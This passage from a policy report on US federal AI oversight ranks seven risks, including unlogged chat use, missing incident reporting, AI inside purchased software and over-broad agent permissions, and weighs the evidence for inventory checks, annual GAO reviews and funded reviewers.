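The order of the risk points depends on how many people a fault could affect today and how little protection exists against it. An agency could check each early warning sign within a week.

1. **General chat tools outside the high-impact label.** Staff already have these tools, and the required safeguards do not apply. OMB's guidance on privacy does not fill the gap either, since GAO found that as of January 2026 it did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified. To check, draw 200 requests at random from last week's logs, with names removed, and count those about a particular person's health, benefits or job. If such requests make up 2% of the total, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. An agency without logs can read the prompts that staff share with each other, as VA's auditors did.

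2. **Missing incident reporting.** This ranks high because it hides every other problem. Search the agency's incident system for any mention of AI. VA's system receives about 180,000 reports a year, so if AI played a part in only one in 10,000, there should be about 18 a year. Finding none probably means that staff have no way to report it.

3. **AI inside purchased software.** Nobody reviews a feature that nobody noticed. Take the ten products that staff use most, read a year of release notes, and look for AI features missing from the inventory. Local purchases need the same check. At VA's health care arm, field staff may develop or buy AI without formal approval from the central AI offices.

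4. **Agents' permissions.** Fewer people use agents than chat tools, but an agent can do more damage before anyone intervenes. Agents were among the uses GAO examined at the Pentagon. Export the list of agent accounts and compare what each can open or change with what it did last month. An agent that runs under an employee's own login, or can change records it has never needed to change, is a warning.

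5. **Inherited authorizations.** An office may assume that an old security approval covers a new AI feature. OMB's inventory form asks whether each use has an authorization and for which system. Sort the entries by that answer and compare dates. An authorization that is older than the AI feature, with no record of a new review, is the sign to look for.

6. **Expiring discounts.** A price rise mostly threatens the budget, though it can also leave an agency tied to a tool it no longer trusts. Ask the budget office what price it assumed for the chat tool next year, and ask the program office when it last tried a rival model on its own work. "One dollar" and "never" are both bad answers.

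7. **Refused audits.** These come last because AI audits have mostly met with cooperation, and a refusal delays the discovery of a fault rather than causing one. Count the auditors' requests that are more than 30 days overdue. Any refusal without a written legal reason should go to the agency's head.

The first two would also be the easiest to fix. Adding an incident category takes little work, and sampling requests each month takes one person a day or two.

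### Measures the record supports

The data center totals and NASA's AI count are strong evidence that changing definitions ruins comparisons, which is a reason to fix a definition before counting begins. There is only weak evidence that a fixed definition would produce complete lists, since OMB has never kept one long enough to find out. A fixed definition can also be a bad one. A sensible compromise is to let OMB change the definition but require agencies to count under both the old and new versions for one year.

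**Independent checks of lists.** Independent checks have the strongest support of the four. Signed assurances did little to improve the data center lists, while comparisons with a second source exposed omissions at Energy and Homeland Security. A random check would also show whether agencies that auditors had no reason to suspect have fewer gaps. An inspector general could draw 100 software purchases at random, find out which include AI, and look for those in the inventory. If all 100 included AI and none was missing, the true rate of omission would probably be below 3%.

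There is moderate evidence that **annual public reviews required by law** help. Agencies carried out most of GAO's data center recommendations while GAO reported every year, but easier targets also helped, and the law's own effect is unknown.

According to FedScoop, the proposed Great American AI Act would require GAO to evaluate federal progress in adopting AI. This comes close to what worked with data centers, but a review of adoption alone would reward agencies for using more AI. To repeat the data center results, Congress would need to make the review yearly, have it cover safeguards and missing inventory entries, and extend the inventory requirement beyond 2027.

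**Funded reviewers.** The evidence that funding reviewers improves oversight is mostly indirect. Poor oversight and short staffing often occur together, as at FedRAMP and in the Pentagon's responsible AI division, but no audit has compared the same office before and after it gained staff. Agencies are generally losing staff. DefenseScoop (2026) reports GAO's finding that 22 large agencies lost more than 11% of their workforce in 2025.

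As the GCC High review showed, reviewers also need the authority to refuse a popular product, and an agency can accept a refusal more easily if it already has a replacement.
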